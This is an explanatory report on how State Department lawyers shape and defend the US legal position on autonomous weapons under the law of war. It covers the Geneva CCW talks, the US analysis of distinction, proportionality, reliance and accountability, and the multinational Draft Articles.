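# State Department legal advisers and US legal positions on autonomous weapons

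## Who forms the US legal position

State Department lawyers help write the official US position on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and help defend it abroad. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Navy has carried one such weapon, the radar-guided Phalanx gun, on its ships since 1980. It can find an incoming missile and fire at it without a person pulling the trigger. The Aegis combat system on the navy's cruisers and destroyers has an automatic mode that launches interceptors at anything that meets criteria the crew has set beforehand. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and decides to fire. Few governments object to shipboard missile defenses. The dispute is mostly over weapons that would search for people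 or vehicles on land, with civilians nearby.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which the US military calls the law of war, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict is under way. Whether they were entitled to go to war is a separate legal question. Three IHL rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and other military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, such as checking the target again or choosing a different hour. An ammunition depot beside a road is a lawful target under the rule of distinction. If refugees fill the road, proportionality may still require the commander to hold fire, and precaution may require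 waiting until they have passed.

These rules are older than the argument over autonomous weapons, much of which is about whether the rules are enough. The argument takes place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's restrictions are in its five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. In 2016 the parties agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, which began work in 2017. Between 80 and 100 governments usually attend, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), a guide to the talks by a former member of the US delegation. Campaigners, academics and the International Committee of the Red Cross also take part. The parties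 set the group's mandate, which for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be binding. When the last session under that mandate opened on August 31, 2026, the group still had no agreed definition of the weapons. One difficulty is that autonomy is a set of capabilities that engineers can spread across sensors, software and communications links, rather than a single object like a landmine.

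The GGE works by consensus, so a sentence enters the year's final report only if no state objects. Delegates often bargain until late on the last night, and carefully drafted provisions are dropped because a state would not accept them. The United States can therefore block a phrase on its own, but it cannot add one if any other state objects. As a result, the reports are better evidence of what Washington could accept than of what it wanted. The reports do not bind anyone, but their wording is worth sending lawyers to argue over because, as Just Security's guide explains, they could become the basis of a treaty. They could also become customary law if states followed them out of a sense of legal obligation.

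### The Office of the Legal Adviser

Most of the State Department's lawyers belong to its Office of the Legal Adviser, known inside the government as L. According to the State Department's *Legal Advisers*, Congress created the post of Legal Adviser in February 1931, with a rank equivalent to Assistant Secretary. Before then, the department's chief legal officer was the Solicitor, an employee of the Department of Justice.

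The fullest public description of the Legal Adviser's job is *Office of the Legal Adviser (L)* (2009), a chapter of the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual. The Legal Adviser reports directly to the Secretary of State and advises the department, and through the Secretary the whole executive branch, on legal questions in foreign policy. The Legal Adviser also takes part in international negotiations, represents the United States at conferences on legal issues, and speaks for the department on legal concerns at interagency meetings.

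The Legal Adviser is supposed to tell the Secretary of State what the law is, even when the answer is unwelcome, and also makes the best case for positions the government has already taken. Brock Dahl, the Legal Adviser at the start of December 2026, described both roles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before taking the post. In *Opening Statement for Brock Dahl* (2026), he called "accurate and objective legal advice" the paramount task, but said the office is also "a legal mouthpiece" through which the country conveys its values abroad. Published US papers on autonomous weapons are written to argue for the government's position. They state conclusions, and any doubts the lawyers raised stay in internal memoranda.

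The 2009 manual lists four regional offices and 17 functional ones in L. The regional offices serve the bureaus that handle particular parts of the world, and each functional office covers a subject, such as treaties, human rights or claims. Autonomous weapons fall mainly to the office for political-military affairs, L/PM. Its work includes the use of force, agreements on US bases and troops abroad, military aid, arms exports, disarmament, military uses of space technology and the laws of war. The manual lists the Geneva and Hague conventions and the CCW under the laws of war. The L/PM entry dates from June 2005, years before governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. It doesn't mention autonomy, but L/PM was already responsible for the CCW, the treaty under which those discussions took place.

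Other offices' responsibilities overlap with parts of the subject. L/NPV, the office for nonproliferation and verification, advises on most arms control agreements. L/UNA covers the United Nations, where the General Assembly has passed yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. If the Geneva talks became treaty negotiations, the treaty office, L/T, would oversee the internal procedure for authorizing American officials to negotiate and conclude an agreement.

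Attorneys in L usually change subjects every two or three years. Amanda Wall's biography at Georgetown Law shows how widely those subjects can vary. Between 2012 and 2021, Wall advised on IHL, war crimes, the use of force and human rights. After two years on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, Wall returned to run L's legal work on management and diplomatic security. Nothing connects Wall with the LAWS talks in particular, but such rotation makes it risky to infer from someone's present title what that person worked on five years ago. It also makes continuity in the US position depend heavily on files and on the few people who stay in the same role.

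### Losses and a coming vacancy

The office's leadership has changed quickly over the past two years. The Senate confirmed Reed Rubinstein as Legal Adviser in May 2025 and confirmed Brock Dahl, by 49 votes to 44, to replace him in 2026, according to the congressional news service Legis1. Dahl had been deputy general counsel for operations at the National Security Agency and a partner at the law firm Freshfields, according to George Mason University's profile *Brock Dahl*. He started in the summer. On December 2 he told colleagues that he would resign by the end of the month, according to two unnamed officials quoted in the Associated Press report *State Department sees high-level departures before Democrats take control of Congress* (WDBO, 2026). Dahl was in the post when the Geneva talks ended, but that is not evidence that he shaped what the United States said there.

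When the post falls vacant, the principal deputy legal adviser takes over under the manual's rules, which are based on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act. The Act also lets the President choose a different acting official. The deputy is no longer necessarily a career lawyer. Christina Sanford, who left L in November 2025 after 24 years at the department, told HuffPost (*Trump-Era Legal Violations Could Grow After State Dept. Legal Office Exodus*) that the office had always had four career deputies in her time but now had two, and that political staff were taking deputy positions.

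Sanford also said that more than 60 people had left in 2025, from an office of usually 200 to 300, and that work that once took considerable time now had to be done in days or hours. Tommy Pigott, a department spokesperson, replied that the department was pleased former employees had gone if they did not want to carry out the President's policies. Later that December, five former officials told Ahmed (*Fear of retaliation grips State Department lawyers*, 2025) that lawyers in L feared punishment for suggesting that the administration's plans might break the law.

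It is unclear how much of this affects work on autonomous weapons. Sanford ran the section for human rights and refugees, and neither she nor HuffPost broke the departures down by section. It is also unclear whether the department's 2025 reorganization changed L/PM's remit. The reorganization abolished the Office of Global Criminal Justice, which dealt with international crimes, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told legislators that L would cover its work, so a smaller office took on more. If the former officials are right about the fear, it would most likely damage the internal advice that outsiders don't see. The public position could stay word for word the same while fewer people inside felt free to question it.

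### The lawyers in Geneva

Michael Meier did more than most to articulate the early US position in public. He was an attorney-adviser in L/PM from 2009 to 2016 and headed the US delegation to the informal expert meetings on LAWS, which the CCW parties held from 2014 to 2016, before the GGE existed. The delegation argued that existing IHL governs autonomous weapons and that states should review the legality of any new weapon before fielding it. It preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force rather than "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners favored. It also considered talk of a treaty premature.

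The American statements were modest commitments. Statements at an expert meeting create no treaty obligation, and these left open whether the United States would build such weapons. But they did commit it to testing each weapon and each use against existing law, and a later delegation could drop that method only by explaining itself to governments that had the earlier statements on file. Meier later became special assistant for law of war matters to the Judge Advocate General of the Army, its most senior uniformed lawyer. Career moves like his help explain why the State Department and the Pentagon tend to use the same vocabulary.

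Charles Trumbull, another State Department attorney-adviser, argued in a personal capacity that existing law can regulate autonomous weapons. His work is useful because it sets out reasoning that official papers compress into a sentence or two. That reasoning is his own, even where it closely matches the government's.

Jessica Thibodeau, who served on the US delegation from 2022 to 2025, wrote the August 2026 guide to the talks. She was an attorney-adviser in L for a decade and its lead attorney on IHL questions arising from Russia's war against Ukraine and the conflicts in the Middle East, according to Just Security's *Jessica Thibodeau* profile. That experience would fit a post in L/PM, but the profile does not list one. She was in private practice when the guide appeared and offered it as a personal perspective, so it is not an official statement of the US position. It is still good evidence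 of how the negotiations work and what the US delegation objected to.

Delegations have also included non-lawyers. Larry Lewis, a physical chemist by training who had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, advised the State Department's assistant secretary for human rights and sat on the US delegation on LAWS, according to his Just Security profile.

### Clearance and credit

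A US paper for Geneva has to satisfy several institutions before it leaves Washington. L's attorneys advise the State Department's policy bureaus, which decide what the United States should seek from the talks. The Defense Department's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, has at least as strong an interest, because the department buys the weapons, trains the people who use them and publishes its own manual on the law of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the military services also have lawyers, as well as commanders who will ask what a given sentence would stop them from doing. Drafts circulate among these offices for approval, which officials call clearance, and disagreements can go up to the National Security Council staff.

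Clearance leaves little public record, as an example from another subject shows. In October 2025 a Defense Department official, Charles Young, told Congress that the State Department had taken part in the working group behind the classified legal justification for US strikes on boats in the Caribbean. HuffPost reported that it was unclear whether L's attorneys had questioned that justification internally. Papers on autonomous weapons are less secret, but it is similarly hard to learn what L's attorneys said about them during clearance.

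For that reason, it is safest to attribute a position to the United States. US working papers in the GGE list the country and no author, so attributing one to L/PM or to that year's head of delegation is a guess. Signed texts also need care. *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (Ford 2020) is a paper on LAWS that carries a senior official's name and was published by the office of the State Department's under secretary for arms control. It came from the policy side of the department and offered "thoughts" on public policy, so it should not be read as a legal opinion from L. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives the legal views of the Department of Defense, which, according to its preface, other agencies may not share.

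L publishes the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law*. Each annual volume collects statements, letters, court filings and other documents, in full or in part, that the office regards as showing what the United States did and argued that year. When a statement on autonomous weapons appears there, L is presenting it as American practice, so the Digest is a better guide to that practice than a delegate's later recollections or a press report. The Digest less often shows who wrote a statement, because an entry may name the person who delivered it when a dozen people in different offices drafted it.

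## How the US analysis applies the law of war to an autonomous weapon

The United States set out its legal analysis in a few papers for the Geneva talks between 2017 and 2020, and its later statements mostly refine it. The analysis starts from the premise that IHL binds people and states, not machines. According to the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), people must be able to use the weapon in a way that respects distinction and proportionality. The weapon itself does not need to tell a soldier from a farmer or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Armies have used homing missiles for many years without anyone requiring the missile itself to establish that its target is lawful.

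This premise answers the objection that software will never be able to make legal judgments. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can tell lawful targets from protected people misunderstand the principle of distinction. But a person still has to make the legal judgment, and with some autonomous weapons must do so before knowing what the weapon will find.

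The second premise is that the legal analysis depends on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, not on how sophisticated its software is. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) compares the software to rocket fuel: the law of war does not distinguish between solid and liquid propellant, and it should not distinguish between types of algorithm. The comparison is limited because the type of algorithm can affect how well people can predict what a weapon will attack, whereas fuel does not affect which target a rocket hits. The US analysis accounts for this indirectly, by considering how reliably the weapon performs.

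### Three uses of autonomy

The United States sorts its cases by how the weapon is used, because use matters most. The US paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) describes three scenarios drawn from past military practice. The US delegation raised them again in Geneva in September 2020. It suggested in *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020) that working through them might show whether governments that disagree about new law actually disagree about what existing law requires.

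In the simplest scenario, the operator has already picked the target, such as an enemy air-defense battery, and launches a missile at it. The missile carries a library of the electromagnetic signals that such batteries emit, and after launch it searches for a matching signal and steers itself to the source. The operator satisfies distinction by choosing a military objective, and considers proportionality and precautions for that target before firing, as with an unguided missile. The United States argues that this raises no new legal issue, and that choosing the more accurate missile may itself count as a feasible precaution. In 2017 it had cautioned that states are not necessarily obliged to use "smart" weapons whenever they have them. If the missile's guidance were so erratic that it struck civilian objects at random, it would be unlawful as an "inherently indiscriminate" weapon, because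 nobody could use it in keeping with distinction.

The Pentagon classes this kind of missile as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into a valley because they suspected there were launchers there, the missile would select targets that nobody had chosen.

Other systems only provide information for human decisions. A counter-battery radar tracks incoming shells back to the gun that fired them, and an officer uses the location to direct return fire. The officer must decide whether the location is a military objective, what harm a strike would do to civilians nearby, and whether there is time to check further. The radar is a lawful source of information for those decisions. A strike becomes unlawful if the officer relies on the radar unreasonably or ignores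 the civilians around the gun.

The hardest case is when a weapon engages targets nobody knew about when the crew activated it. The United States gives the example of an active protection system, which shoots down rockets and missiles aimed at a vehicle or a base. The commander knows of a general risk of attack but has no particular rocket in mind. The commander can still comply with the principle of distinction by intending to hit only incoming projectiles, if the system is reliable enough to carry out that intention. The commander can also direct the weapon at an area that is itself a military objective, such as a mountain pass that enemy tanks would have to use.

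To assess proportionality, the commander estimates the civilian harm expected from activating the system and compares it with the military advantage. The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists factors that should inform this estimate: whether civilians will be in the area while the system is running, how well it selects targets, what happens to bystanders when it hits a target, how many military objectives are in the area, and how effective the precautions are. Those precautions might include warning civilian air traffic, monitoring the system as it operates, and using rounds that self-destruct in flight if they miss. Activating the system would be unlawful if the expected harm were excessive, if the system could not reliably hit what the commander meant it to hit, or if the commander skipped a feasible precaution.

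The 2019 paper supports this reasoning by comparing autonomous weapons to anti-tank mines, which an army can lay lawfully without intending to destroy a specific tank. The comparison shows that the law does not always require a person to choose each target. But it also supports the case for a treaty, because governments wrote a CCW protocol with specific restrictions on mines instead of relying on the general rules of IHL alone, and treaty advocates want roughly the same for autonomous weapons.

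The timing of the commander's judgment is also a difficulty. The United States points out that the rules govern attacks, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. In its own example, however, the commander assesses proportionality at activation. That works well for a system that fires at rockets over a base for an hour. But if a weapon searches roads for several days, civilians will move and the estimate will go out of date. The US papers set no limit on how long such a weapon may run, although they say that monitoring it, and stopping it if circumstances change, may be a feasible precaution.

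### When a commander may rely on a machine's assessment

If a system reports that a vehicle is military, the United States holds that a commander may rely on that assessment only if doing so is compatible with the duty to exercise due regard to reduce the risk of harm to civilians. It names three factors: how accurately and consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones; whether the commander gives the assessment appropriate weight relative to other information, such as intelligence reports; and how urgent the decision is.

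The 2019 paper contrasts two cases. If a system rarely produces false positives, intelligence supports its assessment, and the commander must decide during combat, relying on the system seems reasonable. If the system often makes mistakes, the context contradicts its assessment, and there is no need to decide quickly, the commander should look for more information before striking. Most real decisions will fall between these cases, and the United States sets no maximum error rate.

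An invented example shows why it would be hard to set one. A system monitoring vehicles on a road flags 95 percent of the military ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones. On a quiet road 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, while near the front 80 of 100 are.

| Invented case | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military share of flagged vehicles |
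|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 20 | 980 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Near the front | 80 | 20 | 76 | 0.4 | 99.5% |

The system is equally accurate in both places. But on the quiet road about half of the vehicles it flags are civilian, because 2 percent of a large number of civilian vehicles is about as many as 95 percent of a small number of military ones. An officer who knew only that the system wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles might think a flagged vehicle was almost certainly military. For 95 percent of the flags on the quiet road to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 1,000.

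Other information can make up for much of this. If a second check had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently of the first, the vehicles flagged by both on the quiet road would include about 18 military ones and 0.4 civilian ones. If both checks mistook the same type of water truck for a missile launcher, the second would add very little. Even near the front, the officer would have to consider who was standing beside the vehicle and whether waiting would reduce the harm.

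The US test can accommodate all this. The number of military objectives in the area is one of its proportionality factors, and the information a commander should weigh includes the "operational context." But the test doesn't include the arithmetic, and a commander who looked only at the false-positive rate could get the answer badly wrong.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that commanders will apply such a test well. The group, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, was writing about systems that advise people rather than about autonomous weapons, but its objections are relevant to all three factors. It argues that militaries are fielding systems before testing them adequately, so their error rates in the field may be unknown. People also tend to defer to a machine's output even when it may be wrong (automation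 bias). And an army that adopts AI to strike faster should not be able to use urgency as an excuse for skipping checks.

The objection about urgency points to an ambiguity in the US position. The 2020 commentaries include as a factor whether "more time could be taken" before a decision, which suggests that a planned strike should wait for better information. But they also treat a decision made during combat operations as a sign of urgency, and that could cover most of a war. Human Rights Watch cites reports that in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model integrated into it, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed, and some critics blamed over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian casualties. These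 reports do not establish that any particular strike was unlawful, but they suggest that much of the time pressure in a modern campaign may come from the attacker's own choices. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States added that reliance on a machine must be in good faith and consistent with due diligence, and that whether such reliance is lawful may depend on what alternatives were available.

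### Reviewing a weapon before its use

A commander in the field cannot measure a weapon's error rate, so much of the analysis depends on work done earlier. Pentagon policy requires an authorized attorney to review the legality of every weapon the department intends to acquire. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force are generally responsible for reviewing their own services' weapons, so there is no single review board. Military lawyers were reviewing weapons before this policy existed. During World War I, the Army's lawyers advised that new armor-piercing ammunition was lawful, though pilots hesitated to use it for fear of how the Germans would treat them if captured.

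The legal reviewer mainly asks whether the weapon is illegal in all circumstances. It would be if a treaty banned it, if it was by nature a cause of unnecessary suffering, or if it was inherently indiscriminate. This is a fairly low bar, because a weapon can pass if forces could use it lawfully in some circumstances, particularly those of its intended use. Reviewers can't answer most targeting questions without the facts of a particular operation. The United States acknowledges that autonomous weapons are unusual in this respect. Engineers program their responses in advance, so designers can consider some targeting questions during development. For certain autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, requires legal review before formal development and again before fielding.

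The 2020 commentaries also recommend a new review when engineers modify a weapon or commanders want to use it in a significantly different way. In the invented road example, good test results near the front could be a poor guide to how the system would perform on a road full of civilian traffic.

The United States considers legal reviews of new weapons good practice but does not accept that international law requires them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol and does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which could bind it without a treaty. It also holds that the law of war does not require rigorous testing as such, yet its account of reasonable reliance assumes that someone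 has tested the weapon. On the US view, then, the main safeguard is national policy, which a later administration could weaken without breaching any international duty to review or test.

### Who is responsible when civilians die

The United States applies existing law to questions of responsibility. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, including their use of autonomous weapons. Individuals are responsible for their own decisions, and using a machine does not excuse them. The 2020 list of such people runs from designers and acquisition officials to commanders and operators. Investigators must judge a decision by the information available at the time, and unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such." However, a commander who deployed a weapon knowing that it was faulty could still have broken the law.

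The US papers are less clear about how much care the law requires. In 2017 the United States called this a complex question and referred to the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. There is little practice to consult for a new kind of weapon, and the armed forces that field it first will create much of that practice.

Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that existing law would leave an accountability gap. A crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine cannot have the second. The person who deployed it would be directly responsible only if they intended to commit a crime with it. Command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew or had reason to know about, would not fill the gap. The machine would have committed no crime in the legal sense, and the commander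 might have had no warning, might be unable to stop the machine because it acted too fast, and could not punish it afterward.

Victims would also struggle to sue, because US law generally shields the government and its contractors from claims over combat. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, that immunity barred the passengers' heirs from suing the United States. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that operators cannot foresee or prevent the errors of AI systems they cannot understand.

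In its 2024 submission, the United States replied that new technology could improve accountability. Militaries carry out their legal duties through responsible commands, in which each person answers for the decisions in their role. Autonomous weapons could also automatically log how they operated, which would help investigators.

Part of the Human Rights Watch argument depends on treating the weapon as a subordinate soldier. If it is only a weapon, the question is what the commander decided, and it does not matter that the weapon cannot commit a crime. Human Rights Watch anticipated this reply and answered that the commander would probably not have foreseen the harm, which is a strong answer for a weapon's first unexpected failure. The law article *War Torts* also concludes that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly,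 and that nobody can or should be criminally liable then.

The answer is much weaker for errors that tests have already measured. Nobody could predict which civilian vehicles the hypothetical system would flag, but anyone who had read the test results would expect about 20 on the quiet road. Those errors would not be malfunctions, because the system would be performing as its testers predicted. The US rules require the commander to include such errors in the estimate of civilian harm, and a commander who ignored them could not reasonably call the resulting deaths unforeseeable.

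State responsibility covers some of what criminal law misses. Pacholska, a legal scholar, argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, though it may create difficulties for individual responsibility. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2015 that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible. But a state is responsible only for wrongful acts, so if it successfully describes an incident as a malfunction, it may also have no violation to answer for. Much therefore depends on who investigates, and the military that used the weapon will hold most of the evidence.

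Logs would help with some of this. They could show what the sensors detected, what the operator saw and how long the operator had to respond. They could also establish that a commander knew about earlier failures. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's error would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. The error should do so if the robots all run the same software. But a log of inputs and outputs may not show why a machine-learning system chose a target, and it cannot prove criminal intent if nobody had any. The government might also withhold the log as a state secret.

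The appeal to responsible command leaves more questions unanswered, because commanders can assign every duty in the chain of command without giving people the knowledge to carry those duties out. SIPRI (2022) observed that the policy debate had included little discussion of how people would be held responsible in practice.

### Trumbull's argument

Charles Trumbull, the State Department attorney-adviser who wrote in a personal capacity, examined this problem more closely than the official papers do. In *Autonomous Weapons*, Trumbull (2020) agrees with those papers that IHL's obligations fall on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines, and that IHL does not categorically prohibit autonomous weapons. The 2019 US paper calls IHL a "comprehensive framework," but Trumbull writes that technology is rapidly outpacing the law's "more glacial evolution" and that AI will pose harder challenges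 to current interpretations.

The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law* describes what Trumbull calls the "distributed knowledge problem." A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon depends on programmers, testers, intelligence units, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Each may have important information that the commander lacks, which makes it difficult to hold any one person accountable for the result. The usual test under international humanitarian law is whether a commander acted reasonably, compared with what other commanders would have done in the same position. Trumbull points out that this comparison will be unclear until militaries have more experience with the weapons.

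Trumbull also proposes a standard that the US papers do not. Where there is no clear intent to commit a war crime, prosecutors would have to show that someone acted recklessly. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Under that standard, an officer who knew about the invented system's errors and still let it fire at every flagged vehicle on the quiet road might be guilty, while one who had misread the test report probably would not be. Trumbull suggests that states develop professional norms and rules of engagement to help distinguish reasonable conduct from recklessness.

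Trumbull is also more open about the limits of testing. A weapon that learns may behave differently in the field than in tests. The Regulatory Review reports that Trumbull does not think this makes such weapons unlawful and considers a universal testing standard impractical. Trumbull recommends non-binding good practices on quality control, testing, failsafes and training.

To prevent an accountability gap, Trumbull would emphasize the responsibility of states more than that of individuals. This makes sense when knowledge is spread across a large organization, because the state is responsible for all of its armed forces. But it would help with careless deployments only if governments accepted that carelessness can make an attack unlawful. The US papers leave the standard of care largely to military practice.

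## How the legal position became negotiating text and a political declaration

The US papers were not binding, so the United States needed other states to endorse a shared text to spread its view of the law. It backed four such texts between 2019 and 2023. The texts that covered autonomous weapons in the most detail had support from the fewest governments.

### From principles to draft articles

The GGE affirmed eleven Guiding Principles, and the CCW's parties endorsed them in 2019. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States later annexed them to their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under the principles, IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Others concern hacking, the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons, and the possible use of autonomy to improve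 compliance with IHL. Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology, which fits the US premise that the law binds people, not machines.

Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia and China accepted these principles too, and the wording is general as a result. One principle requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but only "in accordance with" their obligations under international law. The United States could agree to that without accepting that Article 36 binds it. The GGE also affirmed the principles without prejudice to later discussions, so a government could endorse all eleven and still support or oppose a treaty.

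The United States then sought a more detailed text that would still be non-binding. In 2021 it recommended a code of conduct, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law. In March 2022 it joined the other five governments in proposing "Principles and Good Practices" on autonomous weapons. The United States later said this text was meant to turn the GGE's past conclusions into a guide for state practice. The six governments could have followed it immediately without ratifying anything, but the GGE could adopt it as its standard only by consensus.

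In March 2023 the same six governments submitted the Draft Articles, and Poland joined them in May. The articles look more like a treaty, with numbered provisions and frequent use of "must." They also follow the two-tier approach that many states in the GGE favored, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

### What the Draft Articles would change

Article 7 provides that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation." The sponsors therefore present each clause as either restating IHL or recommending a way to comply with it. But some clauses come close to creating new rules, and at least one is less strict than the law it restates.

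The first tier, in Article 1, lists three kinds of system that states must not design. The first is a system designed to target civilians or spread terror among them. Using such a weapon is already illegal, but the clause also prohibits designing one. A state that built one would violate the clause even if it never used it. This would create a new obligation, but Article 7 rules out new obligations.

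States also must not design systems whose engagements would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm. This rule is close to the existing ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, and "invariably" makes it very narrow. A weapon that always destroyed a city block would cause excessive harm if used against a single sniper, but might not if used against the headquarters directing an invasion. The clause would therefore not ban the weapon, and commanders would have to judge each use under the second tier.

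The last and most novel of the three bans covers systems designed to conduct engagements that "would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators" using them. Its scope depends on who is right about accountability. In the US view, people are always responsible for their decision to use a weapon, so the ban would cover very little, perhaps a system that activated itself or attacked outside its assigned mission. If Human Rights Watch is right that often nobody could be held liable for a machine's errors, it could outlaw most autonomous weapons. The sponsors presumably intended the narrower reading.

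Article 1 also allows states to develop only systems whose effects people can anticipate and control as far as the existing legal rules of distinction and proportionality require. The article then lists measures that states "should" take, including rigorous testing, legal reviews, and features that limit a system's targets, operating time and area. Washington treats all of these, even the testing and reviews, as recommendations.

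The second tier regulates every other autonomous weapon.

| Article | Main content | Does it add an obligation? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attacks must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Reliance on a machine must be in good faith and show due diligence. | No. It restates the three rules and interprets the care they require. |
| 3 | Commanders and operators must intend to strike military objectives or deny the enemy a military location. The system needs "adequate reliability." | No. It applies distinction to these weapons and sets no minimum reliability. |
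| 4 | Commanders must not use a system after assessing that the expected civilian harm will be excessive. | No. It restates proportionality somewhat loosely. |
| 5 | Commanders and planners need to assess feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring or a different time or place. | No. It restates the duty and gives examples. |
| 6 | States should train personnel, investigate incidents and provide understandable controls. | No. It combines ways of carrying out existing duties with advice specific to autonomous weapons. |

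Article 3 refers to "specific or potential targets." The word "potential" covers weapons such as active protection systems, so the sponsors included the US answer to the hardest of its three scenarios.

Article 4 is looser than the usual rule, which forbids an attack expected to cause excessive harm. It applies only if the commander "has assessed" that the harm will be excessive, so a commander who made no assessment would not breach it. That omission would probably breach the due diligence requirement in Article 2. Article 5 could lead to more use of autonomous weapons, because under it commanders may need to consider using one if that would be a feasible precaution.

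If the GGE had adopted the articles, many governments besides US allies would have accepted much of the US account of how IHL applies. Legal reviewers in countries without their own policy would have had a checklist. Adoption would also have made it harder to argue later that existing law requires more.

The GGE did not adopt the articles or any of the rival proposals. At its May 2023 session, it endorsed four sets of non-binding conclusions about complying with existing law. The sponsors resubmitted the articles in 2024 and again, under the Trump administration, in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists eleven sponsors in 2025. Poland, Czechia and the three Baltic states, all US allies, had joined since March 2023.

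### The argument over a treaty

The main US argument against opening treaty talks was that other work should come first. In March 2023 the US State Department argued that governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so a negotiation would probably fail. It wanted the GGE to first clarify what IHL requires, and argued that even states that wanted a treaty should support the joint proposal as an intermediate step. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said that after clarifying what IHL requires, the GGE should identify whether any legal gaps needed to be addressed.

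Negotiating a ban is hard when governments cannot agree whether it covers a homing missile. But the US sequence has no clear end, because in a group that works by consensus, any state can prolong the clarifying stage by disputing a clarification. The United States had also held for years that the GGE did not need a working definition, because IHL applies to every weapon. In 2024 it acknowledged that the lack of agreement about the weapons' characteristics had led governments to different views of what the talks should produce.

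The United States also argued on humanitarian grounds that new restrictions could slow the development of precise "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians. It added that autonomy can give people more time. For example, a defense that stops incoming missiles may spare a government the need to retaliate immediately. For such reasons, the United States was not persuaded that the security risks called for new arms control measures.

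This argument works best against a total ban. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that support has grown for a two-tier instrument. Such an instrument could leave precise weapons legal under restrictions.

Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* reported that 33 nations had already called for a binding instrument at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023. Human Rights Watch and many treaty supporters believe existing law leaves gaps, including an accountability gap and others concerning attacks that IHL clearly permits. In the 2024 talks, New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued for keeping autonomous weapons out of areas where civilians are present and using them only against objects. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits, saying that compliance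 depends on the context.

Clarifying IHL cannot resolve that disagreement. Enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets, so a clearer statement of the law would confirm that a commander may use an autonomous weapon against them. A government that thinks no machine should select a person to kill needs a new rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took that view in 2024, calling the targeting of humans by such weapons "a moral line that must not be crossed." The US plan to clarify the law first and then look for gaps does not obviously address the objection that the law permits something it should not.

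Many treaty supporters appeal to the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble to an 1899 Hague convention on land warfare. Where no treaty applies, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch treats it as a test for new weapons. The group argues that machines cannot show compassion or respect human dignity when they kill, and that public opposition to such weapons is evidence of what the public conscience demands.

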